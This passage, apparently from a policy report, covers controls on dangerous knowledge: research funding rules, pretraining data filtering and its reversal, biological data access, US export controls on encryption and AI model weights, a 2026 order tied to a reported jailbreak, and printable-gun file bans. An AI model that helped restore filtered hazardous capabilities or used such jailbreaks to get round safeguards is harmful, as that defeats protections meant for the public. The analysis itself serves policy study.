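The Dutch government had a legal power that the board lacked. It insisted that European rules on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the revised paper to Science. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. His medical centre then challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. In 2015 an appeal court set that ruling aside without deciding whether publishing such research requires a licence. Export law can therefore act as a control on publication, at least in Europe.

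The United States has since concentrated on deciding which experiments to fund. A White House policy published in 2024 required researchers and their institutions to assess risky work on pathogens before starting it. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy took effect, President Trump signed an executive order that remains the basis of the American approach. It paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly, work that could make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible with serious consequences for society. It also ended such funding in countries of concern such as China and Iran, and allowed agencies to bar violators from federal funding for up to five years. The White House science office had 120 days to replace the 2024 policy and missed the deadline.

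A funding rule can stop a dangerous experiment before there is a paper to suppress, which is an advantage over what the board tried in 2011. But it doesn't apply to laboratories that use private or foreign money, and the order could only call for a plan to deal with private research in the United States.

### Leaving hazardous text out of a model

Some people want to restrict AI research itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban research leading toward AI far more capable than people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes review before publication among 28 possible ways to check compliance. Detecting banned research would be a serious problem. Scher cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in two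 well-known models took less computing power than eight high-end chips provide, which is too little to detect reliably.

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict enormous quantities of text. AI developers can filter hazardous documents out of that text before pretraining starts, so the model never learns from them. Because the documents stay public, filtering controls only what people can learn from one product. This is a much more modest aim than that of nuclear secrecy, but it also burdens fewer people.

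Developers already filter some dangerous material out of training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reports that OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity material from the training data for its open-weight model. Companies publish few details, so most of the evidence on filtering comes from experiments that compare a model trained on unfiltered text with one trained on filtered text.

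Anthropic's experiment with filtering training data had a small effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's margin over chance (2.9 of 8.7 percentage points). Scores on general tests did not fall significantly. However, the unfiltered model did so poorly on the hazardous-knowledge test that there wasn't much knowledge to remove.

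*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer result with models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards. The strict filter removed every document with at least two blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models scored close to chance on the harder version of a test of weapons-related biology knowledge, with no observed loss of unrelated ability. A shorter account, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, mentions slight losses on one general test under the strictest filter. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

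Filtering may work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge and removed individual words or word fragments from the training data. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology.

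These results suggest little loss of general ability, but they are weaker evidence about losses in neighbouring subjects that people need. The experiment counts a model without medical knowledge as a success, but that model would be a poor product for a hospital. Real filters are also less precise than the averages suggest. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) notes that one classifier from the study by O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

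Filters can also miss documents. Shilov and colleagues tried to keep a small model from learning Spanish by filtering Spanish stories out of a bilingual collection, but the filtering quickly became less effective once a few stories slipped through. They also tried training the model to store the unwanted knowledge in a small set of parameters, which the developer then deletes. This method tolerated labelling mistakes better, but it slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) pursues a related approach. A developer could use such methods to keep two versions of a model and give the one with the hazardous knowledge only to trusted users.

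None of these studies measured uplift, and nobody has tested whether people using a filtered model do worse at a hazardous task.

### Putting the knowledge back

A filter's value in an open-weight model depends partly on how hard the filtering is to reverse. Methods that suppress knowledge after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on relevant papers for 10,000 steps, and the models still had less of the filtered knowledge than the unfiltered one.

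That improvement is large in relative terms, but the obstacle is still small in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a training run like that one would cost less than $100 in computing. The text may cost more. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the collection they used, together with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to create.

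Maiwald and colleagues then studied a case where the data cost almost nothing. They trained models to predict protein properties, leaving all viral proteins out of the training data. Unfiltered models got better at predicting the effects of mutations as their size increased. The filtered models made 36% of that improvement on viral proteins and 99% of it on other proteins, so the filter was selective. Its effect varied among viruses, with most of the loss on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and the influenza family barely affected. Further training on the missing sequences, which are mostly public, restored nearly all the lost performance for under $80 of computing, even in the largest model.

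In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made reversal harder by actively suppressing a subject during pretraining as well as filtering it out. In a billion-parameter model, undoing this took over 20 times as much medical text as undoing filtering alone. Nobody has tested this on the protein models, but if the same factor applied, the cost of reversal would rise from $80 to $1,600, which would deter a casual user but not a funded group.

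Further training isn't even necessary if the user can supply the missing document. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a relevant abstract, the models answered questions about it almost as well as the unfiltered one. Filtering removes information stored in the model but leaves its ability to read and explain. Web search can therefore replace the filtered information fairly easily if it is already online. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person with the same search tool could find the document anyway, so the uplift should be small. That may underrate how much AI helps novices find sources.

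### Graded access to biological data

Controlling data makes sense if missing data is the main obstacle to restoring a capability. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Access would be stricter for datasets with more potential to help create dangerous capabilities. Jaspreet Pannu, a co-author, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post such data where strangers can download it untraced. Pannu added that developers who leave out viral data are guessing which data matter, because they have no expert guidance.

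The protein experiments give this idea some support. The models needed data from a viral family to do well on it, and data from other families mostly didn't make up for the loss. Controlling a narrow set of data might therefore limit a narrow set of capabilities without restricting the rest of biology. But data that laboratories have already posted are hard to control, as Morland's facts were. The levels could be most useful for measurements nobody has made yet, provided that laboratories elsewhere don't publish the same ones.

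A companion proposal for the models, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) from the security nonprofit NTI, recommends matching access to each tool's risk and checking who the users are. It asks funders to offer cheap hosting to developers who follow these rules. Without that, a university laboratory would have to keep paying to host its model long after its grant had ended, whereas posting the model for anyone to download costs almost nothing.

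The burden on lawful users could be worst in an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers what would have happened if the data levels had existed in early 2020. They might have restricted studies that laboratories around the world urgently needed, on how mutations changed the virus's ability to enter cells and escape antibodies. A graded system could avoid this by approving users in advance and relaxing the rules quickly during an outbreak. But the American government could not arrange something similar for just two papers in 2012, even with months to do it.

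## Export controls on technical data, from encryption to AI models

The Dutch government applied export law to a single influenza paper, but most of the companies and laboratories that deal with export law have foreign customers or foreign staff. The United States has unusually detailed rules on exporting information, which it used against encryption software in the 1990s and against two AI models in 2026.

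### What counts as technical data

The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the weapons and other military items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses), such as advanced chips.

Under the ITAR, technical data is information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a listed item, including blueprints, plans and instructions. The EAR use "technology" for information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their export lists, defines it in nearly the same way. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that Wassenaar's rules cover information only if it is needed for an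 item to reach the performance level at which controls begin. A metallurgy textbook isn't covered, because it helps someone design fighter engines but doesn't contain the information that makes them better than an airliner's.

The ITAR also cover teaching. An American who trains foreigners to design or make a listed weapon provides a "defense service" and needs approval, even if everything in the course is public. That rule makes sense only if a teacher adds something that public documents lack.

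Information can be exported without leaving the country. Under the deemed export rule, an engineer in Ohio who explains controlled technology to a foreign colleague has exported it to the colleague's home country, unless the colleague is a permanent resident or refugee. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, partly for letting two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, work with data from an Air Force project on drones. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

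Two exemptions keep these rules from covering most of science. Published information is generally exempt, since a licence requirement can't stop foreigners from reading what is in a library. Fundamental research is exempt if scientists would ordinarily publish the results and have not accepted restrictions on them. Roth's work did not qualify as fundamental research because his military contract came with restrictions.

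### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades its main users were soldiers, diplomats and spies, and the Munitions List covered it along with tanks and missiles. By 1990 an ordinary personal computer could run strong encryption, and software companies wanted to sell encryption products abroad. American intelligence agencies feared losing the ability to read foreign messages.

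The government compromised by basing its export rules on key length. From 1992 it readily approved exports of mass-market software with 40-bit keys, while stronger products usually needed individual licences. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 workstations to try 100 billion keys an hour and found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. At that speed, trying every key would take 11 hours for 40-bit keys and about 82 years for 56-bit keys. It would take about 4 × 10²³ years for the 128-bit keys in browsers available to American customers.

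In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave anyone strong encryption for email. Someone posted it online, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, then closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

Printed books were exempt. In 1994 the State Department decided that a cryptography textbook containing source code could leave the country freely, but that a floppy disk with the same code was a munition. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program, without anyone having exported a file.

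Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the licensing system itself in a 1995 lawsuit. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department said he would need a licence to publish its source code online. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and later that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before publication. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed, two to one.

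The same court withdrew that ruling a few months later so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, though people often cite it as the end of the matter. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003. In a suit by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were constitutional.

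President Clinton moved most civilian encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's rules at the end of 1996. In January 2000, Commerce let companies sell retail encryption products with keys of any length to most foreign customers after a one-time review. People could also post publicly available source code if they notified the government. Some reporting duties and restrictions on embargoed countries remained.

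### Failure or useful delay?

The encryption controls failed for the people who wanted encryption most. A foreign government or a careful criminal could get strong encryption throughout the 1990s. The controls failed on reach because PGP was abroad from the start. They also failed on substitutes, as a 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

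Others think the controls gave the intelligence agencies years of easier access to ordinary traffic. Most people use whatever security comes with their software, and companies disliked maintaining a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everybody else. Even many Americans used the weak version of the Netscape browser, because downloading the strong one required extra checks. PGP was free but hard to use. In a 1999 study by Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar, only four of 12 people could correctly sign and encrypt an email with it in 90 minutes.

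The controls probably delayed mass use of encryption, but nobody can say by how long. They do not seem to have been the main obstacle, because encrypted browsing spread slowly after 2000. Encrypted pages did not make up half of the pages that Firefox users loaded until around the start of 2017. Site owners had other reasons to wait, including the price of certificates and the extra work for their servers.

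Any delay in the spread of strong encryption helped intelligence agencies, because they collect messages in bulk and benefit when millions of people use weak defaults. Controls on weapons knowledge, by contrast, are meant to stop a few determined people, the kind the encryption rules did least to stop.

The rules also harmed civilian security, and some of the harm appeared much later. To serve foreign customers, programmers built deliberately weak "export" modes into the software that protects web connections. In 2015, 15 years after the rules were relaxed, many servers still accepted those modes, and researchers showed that an attacker could trick some modern browsers and servers into using them. The flaw, known as FREAK, affected more than a third of the web servers with certificates that browsers trusted.

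### The intrusion software rule

Wassenaar's members created a similar problem in 2013 while trying to protect human rights. Companies such as Italy's Hacking Team and the makers of FinFisher had sold spying tools to repressive governments. The members agreed to control the systems used to create, deliver or operate "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how programs run. They also controlled technology for developing intrusion software.

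Security researchers also write such software, because the most convincing way to report a flaw is to demonstrate a working attack. When the Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, researchers and companies submitted hundreds of comments, most of them hostile. Google estimated that it would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. Because of deemed exports, an engineer might have needed a licence to discuss a bug with a foreign colleague in the same office.

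Commerce did not adopt the proposal, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. American rules based on the new text took effect in 2022.

The repair worked because researchers could name the activities they needed to protect and government officials were willing to reopen an agreement among more than 40 countries, but it still took four years. The control also did little at first to stop the companies it targeted. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad export licence and withdrew it only in 2016, after a leak exposed the company's customers.

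### Controlling a model's weights

A model's weights are its trained parameters, the numbers needed to run a copy. They are the part of an AI system most like a blueprint, because anyone with the file and enough computing power can use them anywhere. In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which added some weights to its control list for the first time.

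The rule covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, so the threshold would have risen as freely available models improved. That was a sensible way to deal with substitutes, and the old limits on encryption keys had no similar adjustment.

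Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, rescinded the rule and confirmed that the government had never enforced it. This removed the control entry for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the government never enforced the rule, there is no record from which to judge whether controlling weights works.

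A control on model weights would have done little about uplift from hosted models, because the weights never leave the developer's servers when a customer uses the model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Such a control affects thieves, business partners and the developer's foreign employees, but foreign customers can still ask the model questions.

### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted who could put questions to AI models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, ordering it not to give foreign nationals anywhere access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The department did not publish the letter, so this account relies on Bloomberg, which saw a copy and whose report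 News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no quick way to separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) puts the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions.

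The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Rozenshtein summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could get past Fable's safeguards, and he described the result as enabling a working cyber weapon. He also said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official gave Fox Business much the same account, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

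Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It added that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, so the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models.

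Anthropic's defence is that users could get equally good help from other models. If that is right, the order cut foreigners off from one source and left the others open, since the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. If Sacks is right, the jailbreak opened up abilities that users could not get elsewhere, and withdrawing the model reduced the danger at least for a while. Open-weight models still trailed well behind on the hardest hacking tasks that summer, so they were not full substitutes.

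The public evidence doesn't settle which account is correct. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department for the missing facts. Their questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) included whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, and which technical evaluations it had relied on.

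Nationality was a poor test for this danger even if the government had the facts right. An American criminal could use a jailbroken model as easily as a foreign one, while a security engineer at a British hospital was no threat. The department aimed its order at foreigners because export law gave it power over them. Anthropic withdrew the models from everybody, so the control also reached American criminals, but only by accident. By Anderljung and Hazell's formula, the withdrawal had a targetedness ratio of about 1, the same as a total ban.

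The ban harmed people who defend computer systems, among others. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, report that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They argue that these countries must now treat American models as a supply that another government can cut off in days. They recommend negotiating guarantees of access and keeping open-weight models as a hedge. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls push buyers towards other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop alternatives, even inferior ones.

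### When access counts as an export

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions and takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but that this one was broader than any before it.

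The best account of the legal grounds is the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that allows licence requirements where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

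The reasoning was new in several ways. The department may have been treating the model itself as controlled technology, not just its weights or source code, which it had never done before. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 at the latest and had nothing to do with AI. Information counts as technology only if it is required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify such an item. The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick used it to require licences for every foreigner in the world.

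Treating access as an export was the biggest change. A customer in Paris who uses a hosted model sends a question to the provider's computers and gets an answer back, but doesn't receive the weights or the code. The Bureau of Industry and Security had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export, provided they received no code or controlled technology. The cloud computing industry had relied on those opinions for years.

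Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for a bill giving the bureau power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau lacked that power. The bill is good evidence of this but not proof, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency might already have.

A narrower legal argument is that a model's answers can themselves contain controlled technology, and that sending such an answer to a foreigner is an export under the ordinary definition. Rozenshtein considers this plausible, but it would justify blocking only those answers. To justify blocking all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop them, which the two sides disagreed about.

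Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, reports that an American legal software company with developers in Canada sued the government after losing access to the models. The company argued, among other things, that the order went beyond what the statute allows. No court seems to have ruled on that argument.

### How access returned

The department relaxed the order in stages. In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. The exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, but it did not apply to Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's explanation that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", though the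 letter gave no details of this commitment.

On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The restriction had lasted 18 days. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Rasser blames the lack of a trusted, standard process for judging a model's risks, which left officials to rely on emergency orders and private pressure.

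The order's most lasting effect may have been private pressure on other developers to cooperate. A separate executive order on 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to work with the government on releases, and seeing a competitor lose its best products overnight gave them a strong reason to volunteer. On 26 June, Mayer Brown notes, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request.

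The rule of 19 November 2026 deals with remote access more conventionally. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on remote access without entirely overturning it.

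The November rule attaches the duty to chips, which are physical objects that someone has to ship and install. It also applies to companies from a short list of countries, so a data centre has to check where its large customers have their headquarters, which is much easier than checking the nationality of every user. However, the rule controls computing power for training and running models, and it doesn't stop a foreign user from asking an American model a dangerous question.

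As of early December 2026, the licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the control on weights are both gone. Commerce does not seem to have issued any general rule that treats access to a model as an export. But it hasn't given up the legal theory behind the June letter, and could apply it again to any developer without notice.

### Can a model's answer be technical data?

The definitions of technical data do not require a human author. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a guidance system schematic is controlled whether an engineer drew it or a model generated it. The article reports a test in which the Law Reform Institute, working with an ITAR expert, asked public models from four leading American developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably be controlled in at least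 one weapon category.

The test shows that models can produce text that looks like technical data. Nobody built anything from the answers, so the test does not show that the answers were correct. A plausible but wrong schematic might give no uplift. The testers also did not measure how much the answers added to what a competent engineer could find in a library.

The obvious objection is that published information is exempt, and models learn largely from public text. The exemption clearly covers an answer that repeats a public web page. It less clearly covers an answer that combines scattered facts into new instructions, or works out something nobody had written down. The government made a similar argument against Howard Morland's hydrogen bomb article. An answer given to one user isn't published merely because anyone can use the model.

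The ITAR's rule on defense services could be a closer fit for AI models, because it covers assistance even when that assistance is based entirely on public information. A model that corrects a foreign user's missile design over several weeks is doing what a human consultant would need approval to do. It is unclear whether the developer is then providing the service. The regulations are written for a person or company that knows whom it is training and what it is teaching them.

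If a model's answer is an export, the Just Security article identifies the developer as the exporter, at least for a hosted model, because the developer decides who gets access and which safeguards apply. Civil liability for export violations is strict, meaning the government does not have to prove intent or carelessness. A developer could therefore be liable for an answer that a user obtained by deceiving the model.

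Compliance would be very difficult. An expert can take hours to decide whether one document contains controlled information, and whether sharing it requires a licence depends on who receives it and where. Sending something to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, while giving the same thing to a South African in the United States might need one, and sending it to a Russian in Russia might be illegal. A model can't verify a user's nationality, and often the user hasn't stated it. A model that refused every question near a controlled subject would be useless to much of the aerospace and electronics industries, whose engineers could turn to Chinese models instead.

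Developers can control access more effectively among their own staff than among customers. Universities and defence contractors already use technology control plans, which combine access restrictions, screening, training and records of who saw what. An AI laboratory could similarly log how foreign employees use an unreleased model and keep certain projects closed to them. This works because an employer knows its employees far better than a company can know hundreds of millions of customers.

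For the public models, the Just Security article recommends that the government concentrate on the most sensitive technologies, accept that some answers containing controlled information will get through, and check whether foreign models give the same help before punishing an American developer. That seems more realistic than applying the export lists in full. Developers train their models to refuse to help with pathogens, nerve agents and cyberattacks, but the lists also cover radar components and machine tools, which most developers have no safety reason to filter.

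## Bans on publishing instructions: printable guns and bomb manuals

Export law restricts what people may send to foreigners, whereas a ban on publishing instructions also applies within a country and makes it illegal to pass on instructions that other people already have. Legislators usually pass such a ban after the first copies are out, so from the start it struggles to reach all of them. At best, it makes copies harder to find, lets police act before anyone makes the weapon, and discourages people from improving the design.

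Some of these laws punish people who share instructions in order to help a crime, or who know that the recipient is planning one. If a chemistry teacher and a bomber's accomplice hand over the same page, only the accomplice breaks such a law. Other laws punish anyone who shares a certain kind of document, whatever the reason. Laws based on intent spare most lawful users, but prosecutors have to prove what the person intended or knew, which is hard when someone posts a file publicly. Laws based on content avoid that problem but burden hobbyists, teachers and historians, and in the United States they have to comply with the First Amendment.

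### The first printable gun

Cody Wilson, then a law student in Texas, co-founded Defense Distributed in 2012. According to von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?*, he aimed to make the state's power to regulate firearms technologically irrelevant. In May 2013 the group posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that an owner could make almost entirely on a 3D printer. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days.

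The State Department then wrote to Wilson demanding that he take the files down. It considered them technical data under the ITAR and treated posting them where foreigners could read them as an unlicensed export. Wilson complied, but people who already had the files kept them, and some reposted them.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, as Daniel Bernstein had argued about encryption. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused, two to one, to let the company post its files while the case continued. The majority reasoned that a wrongful ban would suppress speech only temporarily, but wrongly allowing publication would do permanent harm because nobody can recall a file from the internet. This was reasonable for designs the company hadn't yet released, but less so for the Liberator, which had been circulating for three years. The court did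 not decide whether the files were speech.

The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company distribute its files. Von Sohsten reports that, according to a State Department spokesman, the Justice Department had advised settling because the government would probably have lost on First Amendment grounds.

Eight states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the settlement, and on 31 July 2018 Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, temporarily blocked it. Gun-rights groups that were not part of the case posted the same files that day. In 2019 Lasnik ruled that the State Department had changed its position without following the proper procedure.

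In January 2020 the government tried again by moving most civilian firearms, and the files for making them, from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's rules. More than 20 states sued, and another federal judge in Seattle, Richard Jones, blocked the transfer of the files. In 2021 an appeals court overruled him because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions.

The Commerce Department normally exempts published information from export controls, but it made an exception for some gun files. Posting a file online requires a licence if the file is ready for a printer or milling machine and would produce a complete firearm, or the frame or receiver that American law treats as the gun itself. The rule restricts content, though narrowly, and because it is export law, it does little to stop one American from giving the file to another.

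### New Jersey's ban

To keep printable-gun files from state residents, New Jersey's attorney general threatened in July 2018 to sue Defense Distributed for public nuisance and negligence. The company took the files off its website, then mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards for several months, according to the appeals court's opinion in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026).

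In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a firearm, magazine or component to anyone in the state who is not registered or licensed as a manufacturer. "Distribute" includes advertising or displaying a file as well as sending it, and the sender's purpose is irrelevant. The crime usually carries five to ten years in prison.

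Defense Distributed resumed online distribution in 2020, but it now turns away people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence and everyone outside the United States. The law changed the behaviour of the company it was written for, even though the company's files had already been public for years.

### When is a file speech?

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the New Jersey law. After a long dispute over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit ruled against them on 12 February 2026.

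The plaintiffs had argued that all computer code is protected speech. Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for a unanimous three-judge panel, disagreed. She wrote that the First Amendment covers code that someone uses to express ideas, but not code that only makes a machine do something. In Peter Junger's encryption case, another appeals court had compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Krause answered that code, unlike a score, can have a purely functional use. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who had pointed out that robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery, though that doesn't make it speech. She thought aeronautical charts were a closer comparison. They convey information, but a court has treated them as products because pilots rely on them as they would on a compass.

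Krause said a court should consider five things when deciding whether the First Amendment covers a piece of code:

1. its technical nature, such as whether it is source code for people to read or object code for machines
2. how people use it in context
3. who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine
4. its purpose
5. what it communicates, if anything

The court dismissed the case without applying this test to a gun file, because the complaint lacked the necessary facts. The plaintiffs had listed file formats without showing which ones the law prohibited. Some of the "files concerning" the Liberator could have described its history, which New Jersey doesn't restrict. The plaintiffs also asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, without explaining how. A lower court had offered them a chance to add the missing facts,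 but they declined.

The ruling therefore leaves New Jersey's law in force without holding that it is constitutional. A different plaintiff with a fuller complaint could raise the question again. The panel did rule that the law isn't too vague. It applies only to digital models that can program a printer to make a gun or gun part, and a jury can decide whether a given file fits that description.

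Everytown Law's gun-control lawyers, whose organisation had supported New Jersey in the case, overstate the ruling in the title of *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) is more accurate in complaining that the dismissal rested largely on technicalities. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) even suggests that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code, because the court confirmed that code can be speech.

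### The plaintiffs' argument

In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the plaintiffs' lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), asked the Supreme Court to take the case. They describe the files as "mere information stores" that "do not self-execute". A file makes nothing until someone adds software, equipment, materials and judgment. They therefore consider it a kind of blueprint, with value even to a reader who never prints anything.

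Some critics of the Third Circuit's approach accept that the function of code can matter, but think the court considered it too early. In their view, a court should first recognise that code conveying information is speech, and then ask whether its function gives the government a good enough reason to restrict it. Courts already treat incitement and threats this way. Under the Third Circuit's approach, someone with an unfamiliar technology has to explain in detail why it is expressive before either side has gathered any evidence.

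The order matters because the government has to justify a restriction only if the First Amendment applies. Even if the plaintiffs show that it applies, they could still lose the case. In 2001 the Second Circuit, another appeals court, accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a federal ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. New Jersey could defend its law in the same way.

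The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on 10 April 2026, and the plaintiffs petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 August. New Jersey at first chose not to respond. The docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) shows that the Court asked for a response on 24 September and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. As of early December, the Court had not said whether it would take the case. Its request suggests that at least one justice was interested, but the Court rejects most petitions even after asking for a response.

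On 6 February the San Francisco City Attorney (2026) and California's attorney general sued a network that they accuse of illegally distributing gun files. One defendant, a Florida company, countersued, calling its material "expressive works and technical instructions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026). Blackman and Flores report that a federal judge in Florida found the Third Circuit's five factors persuasive and refused the company temporary protection.

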